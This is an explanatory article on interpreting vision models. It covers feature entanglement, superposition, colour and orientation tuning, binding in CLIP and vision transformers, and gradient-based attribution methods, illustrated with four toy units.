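# Interpreting conflicting and entangled features in vision models

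## What does it mean for features in a vision model to be entangled or in conflict?

A vision model is a neural network that computes something about the content of an image, most often which of a fixed list of objects it shows. Each stage of the network turns the image into a new set of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out which properties of the image those numbers track, such as a colour, an edge at some angle, or a dog's snout. This is hard largely because a number often doesn't track just one property. Features are *entangled* in a representation when researchers can't read or change one there without the other, as when one number rises both for red things and for vertical things. Features *conflict* when they occur in the same image and push the same number in opposite directions, as when one patch of a photograph raises the score for "dog" and another lowers it.

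### From pixels to a class score

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At every position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, so each filter produces a map of numbers that are high where the image matches the filter's pattern. Activity at a given spot raises the result if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The network then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer takes these maps as input and repeats the procedure.

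A layer outputs numbers called *activations*, arranged in maps called *channels*. A *unit* is either a channel or a single neuron, which is one coordinate of a layer's activations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) catalogued many units of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 that researchers in the field often study. Its early layers contain detectors for edges and curves, and its later layers contain detectors for floppy ears, wheels and dog heads.

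A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer adds twice to this running vector, called the *residual stream*. First, an attention module adds a weighted mix of information from the other patches. Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds an update computed from that patch's vector alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the vector at any layer as the sum of the initial vector and everything the attention modules and MLPs have added since. It describes language models, which process words instead of patches, but the same sum applies to vision transformers.

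Both kinds of classifier compute a class score, or *logit*, for each class. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so most of what holds for a unit also holds for a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, usually assumed to be encoded as a direction. A layer with n units can be treated as a space with n axes, where each image is a point and a direction is a vector **v** with one weight per unit. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) defines the feature's activation as the dot product of the layer's activations with **v**, which is the sum of each activation times its weight. A single unit is the special case in which **v** has a one in one place and zeros everywhere else. Barez and colleagues treat this linearity assumption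 as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

The unit axes deserve special attention only in some layers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a ReLU acts on each axis separately, which favours features that line up with units. They say that such layers have a privileged basis. Convolutional layers and the hidden layers of transformer MLPs have one, but the residual stream does not, so there is little point in asking what its individual coordinates mean.

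Attribution maps and adversarial perturbations are two tools for studying entangled and conflicting features. An *attribution map* gives each part of an image or layer a number for how much it contributed to a chosen unit or class score. Shown as a heatmap over a photograph, it might show that the "dog" score came mostly from the snout. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image that alters the model's output while the picture looks the same to a person. An optimisation procedure finds this change by searching for whatever moves the output, so the change gives information about what the model is sensitive to.

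### Four situations that look alike

If a unit is highly active on a batch of photographs that mostly show red vertical edges, at least four explanations are possible.

The colour red and vertical edges may have occurred together in the training photographs, as they would in a collection with many British telephone boxes. The model may still represent them as two separate features that tend to activate together. Olah and colleagues warn that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would correlate strongly but still be importantly different features. The obvious way to tell such features apart is to use images that break the correlation, such as red horizontal edges and grey vertical ones. Correlation can also affect how the model represents features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that small models can arrange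 their feature directions in clusters and cycles when the training features correlate, where other toy models produce regular polygons. So correlated data may lead to overlapping features inside the model, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

**Joint tuning.** Neuroscientists describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which plots its response against one property of the stimulus. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) recounts the classic example, in which the response peaks at one edge orientation and falls off on either side in a bell shape. Under joint tuning, the effect of orientation depends on colour, so the orientation curves for red and grey edges differ by more than a constant shift. (Olah and colleagues use the same phrase for something else, the handover from one curve detector to its neighbour as an image rotates.) Joint tuning is not necessarily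 a defect. Shi and colleagues discuss the related notion of mixed selectivity, where experiments by Rigotti and colleagues (2013) showed that neurons which mix task variables nonlinearly give a population's activity more dimensions, and that this helps a simple linear readout to classify. How often trained networks combine colour and orientation in this way has to be measured.

In **superposition**, a model represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Olah and colleagues found an apparent case in InceptionV1. One layer contains a clean car detector, with positive weights for windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such unit and spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. This seems to work because cars and dogs are largely unrelated. As long as they rarely appear in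 the same picture, later layers can still distinguish them.

Elhage and colleagues then produced the phenomenon in networks small enough to inspect completely. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to represent them. More features could share the dimensions when each was active less often. When the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones at a right angle and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five in a pentagon.

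Features conflict through suppression when an image contains evidence against a unit's preferred pattern and negative weights lower the unit's activation in response. In InceptionV1, earlier curve detectors excite later ones with similar orientations and inhibit those with opposing orientations. The same network has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which inhibit each other over three layers before a later unit responds to both.

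Hamblin and colleagues point out that a ReLU outputs zero for any negative sum, so pushing an already inactive unit further down doesn't change its output. Negative weights matter on images that also excite the unit, where it would wrongly fire without them. They give the example of a banana detector that has to stay off for a duck's bill, which is also yellow and curved.

Superposition can look like suppression, and this is probably the most misleading of the possible confusions. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of six independent inputs, a task that takes twelve hidden units to do exactly. With twelve units, each input affected only its own output, but with ten, eight or six, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. Excitation outweighed inhibition only at the correct output, so the networks still performed well. Someone who saw only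 the excitation and inhibition would report a conflict between features, when the cause was a shortage of hidden units. But such a shortage is not the only cause of inhibition. When the same researchers trained networks on exclusive-or (one input or the other, but not both), even the network with enough units needed inhibition. When both inputs were on, an internal "or" excited the output and an internal "and" cancelled that excitation.

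### What overlap does to a reading

The cost of superposition fits in one line of algebra. Let the layer's activation vector **h** be a sum of feature directions **w**₁, **w**₂ and so on, each of length one and each scaled by the activation *a* of its feature. Projecting **h** onto the direction of feature *j* gives

$$\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{h} \;=\; a_j \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)$$

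The reading for feature *j* equals its own activation plus a sum over all the other features, each contributing its activation times its overlap with *j*. This sum is the *interference*. It is zero if all the feature directions are at right angles or if all the other features are absent. Shi and colleagues give a more general version, in which the readout direction may differ from the feature's own direction and a residual term accounts for whatever the features leave out.

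They also work through a small case, three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so that every overlap is −1/2. Turn on one feature at strength 1 and the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU wipes out the negative ones, and the recovery is perfect. Turn on two and the formula gives 1/2, 1/2 and −1: the right two features, at half strength. With all three on, every reading is 0, and no decoder of any kind can tell the full image from an empty one. In the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues the overlap between neighbours is positive, about 0.31, so a lone feature makes its neighbours look faintly present. A ReLU alone does not remove that. It takes a negative bias, a constant that the unit subtracts first. (Many small interferences of the same sign can together beat the bias, which is one proposed cause of adversarial vulnerability.)

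### Why a polysemantic unit does not prove superposition

A *polysemantic* unit responds to several properties that seem unrelated. The best-known example, InceptionV1's unit 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images optimised to excite the unit contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as distinct things, so Olah and colleagues concluded that it isn't responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share.

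A layer that holds more features than it has units will have polysemantic units, but a polysemantic unit such as 4e:55 does not prove that its layer holds more features than units. In a layer with two units, for example, the cat-face direction could lie along unit 1 and the car-front direction along unit 2, so that each unit has one clear meaning. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees puts the cat face at (0.71, 0.71) and the car front at (−0.71, 0.71). A cat face alone then raises both units to 0.71, while a car front alone raises unit 2 to 0.71 and lowers unit 1 to −0.71 (before any ReLU). Both units are now polysemantic, although the layer still holds only two features in two dimensions. The overlap of the directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the interference term is zero and a projection recovers each feature exactly.

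Shi and colleagues define superposition by feature directions rather than by units. The directions must overlap, and some decoder must be able to recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance. Kriegeskorte and Wei similarly observe that, in brains, quite different sets of tuned neurons can give the same geometry, meaning the same distances between response patterns, because rotation doesn't change distances.

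Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition for reasons other than rotation. Both surveys cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found polysemantic units in networks with more than enough units to give each feature its own. Random starting weights had put several features on the same unit, and a training pressure towards sparse activity kept them there. An Alignment Forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, adds nonlinear feature representations as another possible cause. The observation of polysemanticity is also less reliable than it seems. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in which the top-activating examples of *random* directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those of trained neurons. Nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from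 these other sources.

### Four artificial units

It helps to have some cases where the right answer is not in doubt. Let *r* stand for the redness of an edge and *v* for its verticality, each running from 0 to 1, and define four units:

- averaging: A = (r + v)/2
- conjunctive: C = max(0, r + v − 1)
- redundant: R = min(1, r + v)
- opposed: D = max(0, r − v)

These are illustrations. Nobody found them in a model, and real units rarely have formulas this short.

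| Edge | r | v | A | C | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey, horizontal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red, horizontal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| grey, vertical | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| red, vertical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unit A adds half of redness to half of verticality, with no interaction between the two. Unit C stays at zero until redness and verticality sum to more than 1, so neither can activate it alone, and it behaves roughly like a logical "and". Unit R behaves like an "or", since either property at full strength is enough to activate it and the other then adds nothing. Unit D is excited by redness and suppressed by verticality.

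Changing a horizontal edge to a vertical one raises A by 0.5 whether the edge is red or grey. The same change raises C by 1 only if the edge is red, and raises R by 1 only if it is grey. It lowers D by 1 if the edge is red, but has no visible effect if the edge is grey because D is already at zero. So C, R and D are jointly tuned and A is not, although A responds to both properties just as much as the others do.

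Superposition does not appear in the formulas, which take *r* and *v* as given and leave open how the previous layer stores them. But suppose that layer has only one dimension for both features and stores them in opposite directions, with an overlap of −1. The readout formula then gives r − v for redness, and a ReLU turns this into max(0, r − v), which is unit D. The unit could therefore be suppressing its response to redness when vertical edges are present, or simply detecting redness from a layer with too few dimensions. Shi and colleagues analyse this code. If each feature is either on or off, and is on with probability *p* independently of the other, the readout is wrong only when both are on, which has probability *p*². At *p* = 0.01, that is one image in ten thousand, so D would be an excellent redness detector for a model trained on such images. Deciding between the two accounts takes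 evidence from outside the unit, such as whether a neighbour computes max(0, v − r) and what later layers do with the pair.

Correlated data makes these distinctions even harder to detect. If every training image were either fully red and vertical or neither, A, C and R would give identical outputs on all of them, and D would never activate.

We can learn very little about how features are related from a single photograph, even a well-chosen one. On a red vertical edge, A, C and R all output 1 for three different reasons, and D outputs 0, as it would for a blank wall. An explanation of a given model has to distinguish these cases and identify which relation holds, even though nobody has written down the formulas.

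## How do trained networks encode colour, orientation and shape together?

Researchers have mostly studied this with a method from neurophysiology, in which they show a network many images, record one unit's responses, and look for what excites it. Most of these experiments were done before 2022 on convolutional networks. In 2025 and 2026, researchers largely moved to vision transformers and to the question of *binding*, which is whether a model represents which colour belongs to which shape.

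### Scoring a unit for colour

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, proposed a colour selectivity index based on ordinary photographs. They take up to 100 image crops that excite a unit most, leaving out any that reach less than 70% of its highest activation. They average the crops, weighting each by how strongly it excites the unit, and get one blurry picture. Then they plot the picture's pixels in a colour space that has one axis for intensity, from dark to light, and find the direction **v** along which the pixels vary most. (Pixels on which the crops agree count for more.) The index α is the angle θ between **v** and the intensity axis **b**, as a fraction of 90 degrees. With both vectors scaled to length one, this is

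$$\alpha = \frac{\theta}{90^\circ}, \qquad \cos\theta = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{b}$$

A picture that varies only from dark to light scores 0, an angle of 45 degrees scores 0.5, and a picture that varies only in colour scores 1.

Rafegas and colleagues computed the index for VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained to classify ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes. About 40% of units were colour selective in the first layer, 30% in the second, and around 20% in deeper layers. Selectivity for object classes increased with depth. About 5% of units in the third layer were quite class selective, while more than half of the units in the fifth each had strongest crops from fewer than 40 classes.

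The index uses only the images that excite a unit most, so it misses much of how the unit responds. The averaging unit A and the conjunctive unit C from the previous section both respond most to red vertical edges, so they would get the same crops and the same score. The opposed unit D would also score high, on red horizontal edges, but the score would not reflect that verticality suppresses it. The redundant unit R would score lower, because grey vertical edges excite it fully and lower the average.

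A high score also doesn't show that the network uses colour for anything. Testing that requires changing the input or the unit and measuring the effect on the output. Rafegas and colleagues did this for the whole network by converting test photographs to greyscale. The share of photographs on which VGG-M's top prediction was wrong rose from 27.5% to 51.1%, and the share on which its top five predictions were all wrong rose from 10.1% to 26.4%. So VGG-M does rely on colour, but the test doesn't identify which units matter, and some of the increase in errors may come from greyscale photographs being unlike most of the network's training images.

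### Colour and edges in the first layers of InceptionV1

InceptionV1 combines colour and edges over a few layers. Its first layer contains mostly colour-contrast units and Gabor filters. Colour-contrast units respond where one colour gives way to a nearly complementary one, such as blue to yellow. Gabor filters respond to an edge between light and dark at a particular angle and position. In this network, many units are imperfect examples of either kind. Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights, and units in the second layer add the two members of a pair together, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark.

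About a quarter of the units in the third layer detect lines. The layer also has the first tiny curve and corner detectors, and units that respond to one colour in the centre of their receptive field and another around it. The fourth layer adds black-and-white detectors. Nearly all of their large weights are negative and come from colour units, so they are active when no colour is present. The fifth layer has detectors for the boundaries of objects, which combine several cues, including changes of colour and changes from fine to coarse texture. They respond to a change of colour in either direction. These detectors seem more like unit R than unit C, since one cue can apparently stand in for another, but a list of cues isn't enough to tell.

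The Distill article *Curve Detectors* reports that InceptionV1's curve units were largely insensitive to colour, brightness and texture in tests with synthetic curves, and that they have no meaningful secondary function. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* applies the same kind of test to units that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Each of these units responds to a limited range of orientations, and together they cover the full 360 degrees.

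### Gratings, hues and opponency

Synthetic stimuli let researchers plot a unit's full tuning curve, including the stimuli that lower its response. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) used two sets of these stimuli in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*. The orientation set contained greyscale gratings (blurred stripes) at many angles, stripe widths and offsets. The colour set contained uniform fields at each of the 360 whole-number hues, with saturation and lightness fixed. They took each unit's response to a black image as its baseline. They call a unit *opponent* if some stimuli in a set raise its response above the baseline and others lower it below, and *double opponent* if this is true for both sets.

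Harris and colleagues studied how a network's architecture affects these properties. Their network has two convolutional layers that represent the retina, followed by zero to four more that represent the visual cortex. The second retinal layer is a bottleneck with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 channels. They trained ten copies of each combination of bottleneck width and cortical depth, 300 networks in all, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

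Narrowing the bottleneck raised the share of colour-opponent units in it, to nearly 100% at a width of one, and lowered the share in the next layer. With wider bottlenecks, up to half of the units responded to hue without being opponent. Spatial opponency followed much the same pattern, and most colour-opponent units were also spatially opponent. Depth affected where the opponent units were more than how many there were. However many layers the network had, the last convolutional layer had fewer of them and the one before it had more. Deep networks with narrow bottlenecks learned a simple colour code, with units excited by one extreme of the red, green and blue channels and inhibited by another, while shallow networks with wide bottlenecks had units tuned to particular hues such as orange-red.

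Training produces this opponency. Harris and colleagues found none in networks with standard random starting weights. When they randomly shuffled the colour channels of every training image, most of the colour opponency disappeared but the spatial opponency remained. Cutting the training images into squares and shuffling the squares reduced both kinds, so the two may be linked. The effect of width seems less general. In networks trained on ImageNet, opponency was rarer and the organisation by layer appeared only partially, with the tightest bottlenecks. But those networks classified only 5% to 20% of images correctly, so they are weak evidence either way.

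The larger problem is that Harris and colleagues never varied colour and orientation in the same stimulus. Suppose we also test the four artificial units on each property separately, treating a uniform red field as *r* = 1, *v* = 0. Unit C needs both properties, so it would stay at zero and look unresponsive. A and R would respond to red and to grey vertical stripes, differing only in strength. D would respond to red but appear to ignore the stripes, because its output is already at zero and cannot fall further. For the same reason, D would not count as opponent, even though its formula is a subtraction. A "double opponent" unit has therefore passed two separate tests, but these don't show whether it adds colour and orientation or needs both at once.

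### Testing colour and form together

In *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, Taylor and Xu (2021) varied both colour and shape. They showed each of 50 objects in 12 colours matched for brightness and saturation, and recorded the activations of whole layers in five networks trained to classify ImageNet images. For each object, they calculated how similar a layer's activations were for every pair of colours. They call the resulting 66 numbers the object's colour space. They then correlated the colour spaces of different objects.

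If a layer adds a colour pattern to a form pattern, changing red to blue moves its activations by the same amount whatever the object is, and the colour spaces match. If the effect of colour depends on form, the colour spaces differ. Taylor and Xu found high correlations between these spaces in the early layers of all five networks and a clear fall from the middle layers on. The result held when they replaced correlation with distance in the first step. It also held for silhouettes without texture and for plain bars at 12 orientations, which are the closest test in this literature to the red vertical edge.

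Colour spaces diverged at least as steeply in a network trained on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. Repainting breaks the link between objects and their natural colours, so this result rules out the explanation that the networks had merely learned facts such as bananas being yellow. Networks with random weights showed only a small decline, so most of the effect comes from learning to classify.

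This agrees with an earlier paper, *Color Representation in CNNs* (Rafegas and Vanrell, 2017), which used selectivity indices and found opponent colour codes in early layers and strong entanglement of colour with shape in deeper ones. The entanglement may also cause errors in practice. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) lists the conflation of shapes and colours among the reasons networks fail on photographic negatives.

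Taylor and Xu's measure describes a population of units, though. A layer full of C units and a layer full of R units would both lower the correlation, so the measure can show that colour and form interact, but not how.

### The comparison with primate vision

Researchers long thought that different neurons encoded colour and orientation in V1, the first visual area of the primate cortex. This view may partly reflect their choice of stimuli. A 2015 review, *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship*, notes that most studies had tested orientation selectivity with edges between light and dark, which can miss neurons that respond to edges defined by colour alone. The grey gratings used by Harris and colleagues have the same limitation.

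Garg, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Color and orientation are jointly coded and spatially organized*, used colours of equal brightness instead. They found that a notable proportion of V1 neurons strongly preferred colour to grey stimuli and were also selective for orientation. The study covered more than 4,000 macaque neurons, according to Science News' *Vision cells can pull double duty in the brain*. The two properties seem to mix more further along the visual pathway. *Integration of color, orientation, and size functional domains in the ventral pathway* reports that the regions selective for colour and for orientation overlap partially in V2 and extensively in V4. This looks like the trend with depth in convolutional networks, but the overlapping regions could still contain some neurons tuned to colour and others tuned to orientation.

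Late layers also resemble the visual cortex only loosely. In *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, Tripp (2016) rotated objects and compared the responses of late units in two networks with published recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area important for recognising objects. Most neurons had a single preferred orientation, while most artificial units had broad tuning curves with several peaks.

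### Do shared units cause binding errors?

CLIP is a model that learns to match images with captions, and many systems that take both images and text use its image encoder. CLIP often confuses a red square next to a blue circle with a blue square next to a red circle. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, suspected that units shared between features cause this confusion.

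They made 500 images, each containing one to five simple objects, using 16 features: five shapes, six colours and five positions. They recorded 24,576 neurons in CLIP's vision transformer, took the 30 images that excited each neuron most, and counted how often each feature occurred in them. Dividing each count by the total gives the neuron's *affinity* for that feature. They then calculated the entropy of the affinities, which is low when a few features dominate, and focused on the neurons with the lowest entropy. For one of these, neuron 563 in layer 16, the top features were squares, circles and the colour pink. It was also active on single-object images if the object had at least one of these features, so it is probably not a strict conjunction like unit C.

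A unit that responds to several properties does not prove superposition, as the previous section explained, though Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues consider it proof. They also recorded MLP outputs, which go straight into the residual stream. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect each coordinate to have a single meaning.

To test for harm, they defined a superposition measure for each pair of features, summed over the 1,000 neurons with the lowest entropy:

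$$S(f_1,f_2)=\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\frac{a^{(i)}_{f_1}+a^{(i)}_{f_2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{16}a^{(i)}_{f_j}}$$

Here *a* is the affinity of neuron *i* for a feature. Pairs of features with high S tended to have average image embeddings that were closer together (an embedding is the vector CLIP outputs for an image). They also tended to be easier to confuse, meaning that an embedding more often lay closest to the average of the wrong feature.

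This test correlates two quantities across pairs of features, so it does not show causation. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues call the correlation weak and leave a more direct causal link to future work. A causal test would change the shared neurons and check whether CLIP then makes fewer binding errors.

It isn't clear that S measures sharing. A neuron's affinities add up to 1 by construction, so the denominator has no effect, and S is the total affinity for the first feature plus the total for the second. If one neuron responds only to red and another only to squares, S for red and square is 1 + 1 = 2. If both neurons respond half to red and half to squares, S is again 2, so the formula can't distinguish perfect separation from complete sharing. The outcome has a similar weakness, because confusing red with pink is a different mistake from attaching red to the wrong shape.

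### What binding requires

There is a simple reason why adding colour to shape can't be enough. Suppose a model represents each object as a colour vector plus a shape vector and represents a scene as the sum of its objects. A red square with a blue circle gives red + square + blue + circle. So does a blue square with a red circle, and the two scenes become identical. The artificial units show the same thing if we add up each unit's response over the two edges in a scene:

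| Scene | A | C | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red vertical and grey horizontal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red horizontal and grey vertical | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Only the averaging unit A fails to distinguish the scenes. Joint tuning makes a unit harder to interpret, but a model that pools over positions needs some form of it to represent which colour, orientation and shape belong together.

CLIP's embedding of a scene is fairly close to a sum of vectors, one for each object in the scene. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) estimated each object's vector by averaging over scenes that contain it. On one set of rendered images, sums of two object vectors accounted for 84% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings of two-object scenes, compared with 53% for a network with random weights. When they subtracted one object's vector from an embedding and added another's,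 a *probe* (a small classifier trained on the embeddings) identified the objects in the edited scene about 95% of the time.

So the image embedding contains information about whole objects. Uselis and colleagues trace the problem to how CLIP combines a colour and a shape into an object vector. They found no simple rule that describes this step, and CLIP seems to have come close to memorising each combination. This would explain why the outputs of its image and text encoders don't match for new combinations. When they trained transformers from scratch on synthetic scenes with enough different combinations, the models learned to multiply colour and shape information and could bind new pairs.

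*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a cleaner separation of colour and shape in three models that take images and text. Vectors for 36 colour-shape combinations were more similar when the combinations shared a colour or shape, and which colour or shape they shared made little difference. Adding a colour's vector to a model's activations changed the colour the model reported, whatever the object's shape. This is evidence that the models use the colour direction, which tuning curves cannot provide. The separation is also consistent with binding errors, because a model that encodes colour and shape this independently needs something else, such as position, to connect them.

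Position may well do much of that work in vision transformers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, separate information about which features a scene contains from information about which objects it contains. If F lists the features, O lists the objects and Z is the model's representation, the binding information beyond the features is

$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

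where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The two scenes with a square and a circle have the same F and different O. If they are equally likely, telling them apart takes exactly one bit, and a bare list of features provides none of it.

Huang and colleagues estimated these quantities with probes. The single vector that a vision transformer uses to summarise an image held less than half of the information about objects. Most of that was encoded quadratically, so a probe needs products of pairs of activations to read it. The vectors for the individual patches together held almost all of the information about objects. These estimates depend on the probes, and a better probe might find more in the summary vector. They also show only that the information is present. A later stage that reads only the summary vector can't use information found only in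 the patch vectors.

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) makes the task harder by using crowded scenes. A target 14 pixels high sits among 10 to 50 other objects, some with its colour and some with its shape, so only the combination of the two identifies it. As the title indicates, probes that focus on one part of the image, like the eye does, can recover the binding there.

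*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compared summary measures of a model's geometry with its accuracy on a binding task. Across 26 vision encoders from seven families of training method, it found no pattern linking the two.

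## What does a gradient-based attribution map compute?

An attribution map explains one output on one image, unlike tuning experiments, which use many images. Gradient-based methods compute the numbers in the map from derivatives, which neural network software already calculates for training.

Some gradient-based attribution methods measure *local sensitivity*, which is how fast the output would change if an input changed very slightly. Others take the difference between the output on this image and on a reference image, the *baseline*, and give each input a share of it. Both produce a heatmap, so it's easy to mistake a sensitivity for a share.

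In the formulas below, f(x) is the output (a logit or a unit's activation) and xᵢ is one input number. For the artificial units A, C, R and D, the inputs are redness *r* and verticality *v*, and attributions are pairs in that order. Having separate inputs for redness and verticality makes attribution easier than it is in a photograph, where both properties of an edge belong to the same pixels and a map over pixels can't separate them.

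### The plain gradient

The simplest map is the derivative of the output with respect to each input:

$$S_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The software runs the image forward through the network and then works backwards from f. It multiplies the derivatives along each path from xᵢ to the output and adds up the products. A ReLU passes the derivative on unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive, and sets it to zero otherwise. One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all the pixels. Early saliency maps showed only the absolute value of the derivative. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) points out that this makes positive and negative values indistinguishable.

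On a red vertical edge (r = v = 1), the gradients are (0.5, 0.5) for the averaging unit A, (1, 1) for the conjunctive unit C and (0, 0) for the redundant unit R. All three correctly measure sensitivity to small changes. R is capped at 1 and r + v is 2, so making the edge slightly less red doesn't change R's activation. But (0, 0) is a bad explanation of why R is active, since removing both properties would switch it off.

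### Gradient times input

Multiplying each derivative by the value of its input gives

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The idea of multiplying the gradient by the input comes from linear models. If f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the list of weights, while the products w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ are the amounts that each part of this particular input contributed, and they add up to the output.

For A, the products are (0.5, 0.5), which sum to the output of 1. For C, the products are (1, 1), which sum to 2 although the output is 1. The difference is the bias of −1 in C, which belongs to neither input. For R, the products are (0, 0), which sum to 0 although the output is again 1.

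*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists gradient times input as summing to the output only if the model is linear. This condition is slightly too strict, because the attributions also sum to the output in ReLU networks without biases. For example, the opposed unit D = max(0, r − v) has gradient (1, −1) at r = 1 and v = 0.5. Multiplying the gradient by the inputs gives attributions of (1, −0.5), which sum to the output of 0.5. The −0.5 correctly shows that verticality lowers the unit's output.

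FullGrad, a related method, corrects the total by adding the contributions of the biases. For C, that gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For R, which can be written as 1 − max(0, 1 − r − v), FullGrad assigns the whole output to a bias. The total is correct, but redness and verticality receive no attribution.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, divide up the difference from a baseline x′. The user picks the baseline, often a black image, and blends it into the actual image in equal steps, typically 20 to 300 of them. The software computes the gradient at every step and averages the results. It then multiplies each average by how far that input moved:

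$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The main attraction is *completeness*, which means that the attributions add up to exactly the difference in output:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

To prove this, let g(α) be the output at the point a fraction α of the way along the path. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over inputs of each partial derivative times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), and integrating the sum term by term gives the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal. In practice the equality is approximate because the software uses a finite number of steps.

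If the baseline is a grey horizontal edge (r = v = 0), the path to the red vertical edge raises both properties together. A has a gradient of (0.5, 0.5) along the whole path. R has a gradient of (1, 1) in the first half and (0, 0) in the second, and C has the reverse, so all three have the same average gradient of (0.5, 0.5).

| Unit | Edge (r, v) | Output | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
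|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| R | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| D | (0.5, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The one method here whose totals are always right is also the one that cannot distinguish an average from an "and" or an "or". A better path would not help, because all three units treat *r* and *v* symmetrically and rise from 0 to 1, so any complete method that respects that symmetry must return (0.5, 0.5). This includes Shapley values, which are discussed later under interactions. The gradients do differ along the path, with R's appearing early and C's late, but averaging discards that difference.

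Changing the baseline changes the result. If we start from a red horizontal edge (r = 1, v = 0), the integrated gradients are (0, 0.5) for A, (0, 1) for C and (0, 0) for R, so the three units get different attributions. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with the product x₁x₂, whose attributions at (1, 1) change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) under the same change of baseline. Both results are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines, so an integrated gradients map means little unless its baseline is stated.

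No baseline is obviously correct for photographs. With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so the black parts of a penguin can't receive any attribution, however much the model relies on them. Researchers also use a blurred copy of the image or the average training image (for ImageNet, a uniform grey), or they average the attributions from many training images used as baselines in turn. The straight path is also a problem because the half-blended images along it may look unlike anything in the training data, and training does little to constrain the model's gradients on such images.

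### Saturation and closed ReLUs

The last row of the table is the most worrying. Unit D is off because of the verticality, and setting *v* to 0 would raise the output to 0.5, yet every method in the table gives verticality zero. (The row uses r = 0.5 because r = v would put unit D at the kink of its ReLU, where the derivative isn't defined.)

R also had a gradient of zero, and in both units a ReLU blocks the derivative, but the two cases need different remedies. R is *saturated*, meaning that its output has reached a plateau and no longer changes with the input. The path from the baseline crosses the slope leading up to the plateau, so integrating the gradient along that path recovers the missing attribution. DeepLIFT handles saturation by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, which lets it pass information back through a unit whose derivative is zero.

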